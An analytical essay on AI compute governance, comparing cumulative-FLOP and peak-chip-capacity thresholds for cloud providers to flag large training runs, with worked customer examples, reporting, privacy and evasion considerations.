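In 2024, Heim and colleagues advised providers to estimate both the rate of computation and the total, because a customer might move a partly trained model from one provider to the next. Suppose a customer uses 32,768 H100s for 30 days at each of three providers. At 40% utilisation, each provider would record 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little to trigger the 50% warning for a 10²⁶ threshold. But all three would see a customer with 32,768 connected chips.

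Capacity is less useful if the customer uses several providers at once, which looser training methods may allow. The same run, split among five providers for 90 days, would use about 6,600 chips and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. Heim and colleagues expected splitting to be hard because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above current models, the developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers to stay below it at each. That argument works for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a run slightly above 10²⁶ would need only two providers.

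Researchers have not settled on one measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for international AI agreements, notes that a treaty can set its threshold in FLOP or in FLOP/s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for counting the accelerators in a training run even when officials mainly want other measurements. Without that count, a developer could report on only some of its chips.

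### A model's compute and a customer's bill

The main laws in force use cumulative training compute. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Models above the EU threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can raise or lower that threshold.

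These laws count the compute that went into one model, whereas a provider's running total covers everything a customer used. Most published estimates of training compute include only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The provider's total includes all of that, plus abandoned experiments and inference. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute used to train it. A customer who used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have produced a model that took 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

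Applying a threshold meant for models to a customer's total usage can also flag a lot of unrelated work. At 40% utilisation, about 800 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and about 8,000 reach 10²⁶. A provider that checked every customer above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to check a company that used 800 chips all year only to run someone else's model.

### Five imaginary customers

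The table uses five invented customers to compare a threshold of 10²⁶ total FLOP in a year with a threshold of 10,000 connected H100s held for seven days. The calculations assume 40% utilisation.

| Customer | Compute in a year | Crosses the total line? | Crosses the capacity line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trains one model on 32,768 connected chips for 90 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, on day 90 | Yes, after seven days |
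| B: runs inference on 12 separate groups of 1,000 chips all year | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |
| C: trains one model on 8,200 connected chips all year | 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, on day 357 | No |
| D: runs experiments on 16,000 connected chips for a month | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes |
| E: trains a biology model on 512 chips for three weeks | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | No | No |

If the aim is to find every training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, cumulative usage works better than peak capacity. It catches both A and C, while capacity catches only A. But that aim favours cumulative usage because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single job. If a run above the threshold stays with one provider, the customer's total there must also exceed the threshold.

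The provider has to choose the counting period carefully. If it reset the count every January, a 90-day run that began in mid-November would be split into two counts of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, both below the threshold. A rolling 12-month total avoids this split.

C is also an unusual customer, since a frontier developer would probably not train for a full year. A developer might do so if it is content to be behind or wants to stay below the capacity threshold.

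Each measure produces one false alarm, B for cumulative usage and D for peak capacity. The provider might clear B by measuring its chips' activity, because utilisation during inference can be well below 40%. At 10%, B's true total would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. But a provider with only billing records would not know this. Better measurement would not clear D, because it does hold 16,000 connected chips.

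The table has one customer of each kind, so it can't show which mistake would be more common in practice. Capacity is the better signal for at least one real run. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on GPUs equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could finish the run in about ten days, which is long enough to cross the capacity line, but the run's compute was a fourteenth of the total line.

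### Which measure gives the earlier warning?

For customer A, the provider can confirm the capacity peak after a week, or before the run starts if A reserves the chips. On day 10, A's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11% of the line. The 50% warning comes on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72. If the provider waits until A crosses the line on day 90, the model is essentially finished. Cutting A off would achieve little, because A could already have saved a copy of it.

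A provider can sometimes forecast total usage from a contract. If A signs a contract for 32,768 chips for 90 days, the provider can calculate that A could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so both measures give the same advance notice. Egan and Heim say that contracts will often specify the amount of compute. But if A booked one month at a time, each contract would cover only 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although it would still be for 32,768 chips.

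The largest runs are an exception. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s, those chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The 50% warning would come on day 6, just before a provider could confirm a seven-day peak.

That comparison assumes the customer's total starts at zero, but OpenAI's total would not. At the end of 2025, its whole fleet of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days. Even a yearly count that restarted on 1 January would pass that threshold on 2 January. The total would be no better than capacity at showing when a new run began.

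Early detection of a training run helps a government only if the government hears about the run in time. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, asked BIS to replace its proposed quarterly reports with reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. With annual reports, a developer could plan, start and finish a 90-day run between reports, and it would not matter which measure had detected it first.

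### Cost and privacy

In *Cloud Wars*, Blue and Shankar (2024) compared compute thresholds with anti-money-laundering rules, which often require banks to report any transaction above $10,000. They cited research that found a false-positive rate of 95% to 98% in such programmes. A compute threshold could have a similar error rate, but it would apply to far fewer customers. Holding 10,000 H100s for a week takes 1.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $8.4 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. If 40 customers reached that level and 95% were false alarms, the provider would make 38 unnecessary checks.

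The threshold is still difficult to set. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned BIS that a low threshold would flag more models than anyone could review, while a high one might miss smaller models with worrying abilities. Egan and Heim expected this to matter less because they thought most customers would be far below the threshold or well above it. Runs like MAI-Base-1 weaken that expectation because their scale falls between an ordinary customer's and the frontier's.

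Neither measure exposes a customer's code or data, but a dated record of peaks could reveal when a company started training its next model. A competitor would find that more useful than a yearly total.

The main legal objection applies equally to peak capacity and cumulative usage. *Comments on Department of Commerce Request for Comments on Proposed Rule* (2024), from the software trade group BSA, argued that an earlier BIS proposal for cloud providers conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law that generally prevents providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own large-scale use to the government and that providers only check that they have. Providers could use either measure to decide which customers to check.

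### Scale and danger

Regulators use scale as a stand-in for danger because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think these jumps come from how tests score partly correct answers. If the jumps are real, a much larger run could produce a dangerous ability that earlier models showed no sign of.

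Some dangerous models need very little compute. The law-journal article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The tool was dangerous because of its subject and how people used it.

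Customer E in the table raises the same problem. E's run would have exceeded the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biology models, 10²³ FLOP, but a provider normally can't tell which customers are training biology models. If it applied that threshold to every customer's yearly total, it would have to check anyone who kept a single server with eight H100s busy all year.

Better algorithms also weaken the link between scale and danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from October 2023 with 500 H100s running for a little over six months. That run would fall far below both lines in the table.

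Developers can improve a model after its main training by fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. According to the law-journal article, many of these methods have the same effect as using five times as much training compute, and some have the same effect as using more than 20 times as much. A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raise it to the level of one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

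Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. That is below California's threshold and less than a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out the same summer.

A user can also get better results from an existing model by using more compute for inference, for example by running it many times on a problem and keeping the best answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud providers could watch for dangerous use of this kind, and concludes that such use may not stand out from their other business.

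Feldgoise and Dohmen asked BIS to explain why it wanted to monitor training more than use. Criminals had already used Meta's Llama 2 for malicious cyber activity without needing to train a new model. Heim and colleagues note that more inference compute lets an operator run more copies of a model, or run them faster, and that either could increase the harm from a dangerous model. If large-scale use is the concern, the running total may be right to flag customer B, which a measure of connected chips would miss.

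Supporters of thresholds accept most of these criticisms but argue that scale is still a useful first filter. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and officials can verify the figure afterwards. Definitions based on danger are much harder for a provider to apply. The BIS proposal for cloud providers covered large models with "potential capabilities" that could help with malicious cyber activity. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought this would include almost any model that can write code, and BSA said providers generally don't know enough about a customer's work to judge. Both preferred a compute threshold, despite its flaws.

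The filter is most useful for finding new dangers. Heim and colleagues expect new abilities to appear first in models that need a lot of compute, which only a few companies can train. Knowing about those runs gives officials some time to study the risks before cheaper models catch up. The filter is much less useful for finding those cheaper models, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that enforcement gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls and more people can afford it.

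### Using capacity to open a check and usage to resolve it

Heim and colleagues outline a process that starts with capacity. The provider lists which of its hardware configurations are large enough to train a frontier model efficiently. Any customer that requests one has to pass an identity check and declare what it will use the chips for. The provider then tests the declaration against automatic readings from the hardware and investigates cases that remain unclear. Adding a running total of usage would let the provider keep testing the declaration as the work continues.

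The provider can use the cumulative total to resolve a check. Customer D, for example, requests 16,000 connected chips and declares a month of experiments. If D leaves after a month with a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider knows that D did not train a 10²⁶ FLOP model on those chips and can close the case. If D stays for three months, its total reaches the 50% warning, and the provider can ask what changed. Customer A would declare its training run at the start, and the provider could confirm that A had notified the government.

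B and C never cross the capacity threshold, so the provider has to rely on cumulative usage to flag them. With a warning at 50%, it would contact B after four months and C after six. Network traffic would help distinguish the two, because B would send a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, which Heim and Egan list as a sign of inference, while C would send little outside its cluster. The provider would learn about C late, but half the run would still remain.

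This design opens a case when a customer crosses either threshold. Requiring both would open a case only for A, and not until day 90. The executive order's interim criteria for foreign customers had this weakness.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter rule requiring providers to refuse computing above a threshold to anyone they have not verified. A threshold on capacity suits this rule better than one on cumulative usage, because the provider can refuse a reservation before any training happens.

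A customer could lie in its declaration. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) warned that malicious actors can supply genuine company details and a plausible purpose. The later checks make a lie harder to maintain, since a customer that claims to serve the public but sends almost no data to the internet would look suspicious.

Blue and Shankar object that an exact threshold shows evaders what to avoid. Setting thresholds for both peak capacity and total usage limits this problem, because a developer that uses fewer chips has to train for longer, and 8,200 chips are enough to cross the total-usage threshold within a year. But a developer with 9,900 H100s could still match the estimated compute of GPT-5 in about 195 days without crossing either threshold. A regulator could prevent this only by lowering the thresholds and checking more customers.

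Splitting a run among providers is harder to deal with because each provider's billing data is incomplete, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing their other customers. They would use it for customers whose totals are close to the threshold.

Sharing information about capacity could work better. In the earlier example of a run split among five providers, each provider's total reaches only 20% of the 10²⁶ line, so none would put the customer on its list. But the 6,600 chips at each provider are 66% of the capacity line. If the providers compared lists of every customer above half that line, the customer would appear on all five.

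Instead of relying on thresholds, a provider could ask the few developers that are always above both to declare each large training run in advance. It could then compare the declared number of chips and total compute with its own records. The hardest part would be finding an undeclared run among the developer's other work, because a fleet of more than a million chips has room for several runs the size of A's.
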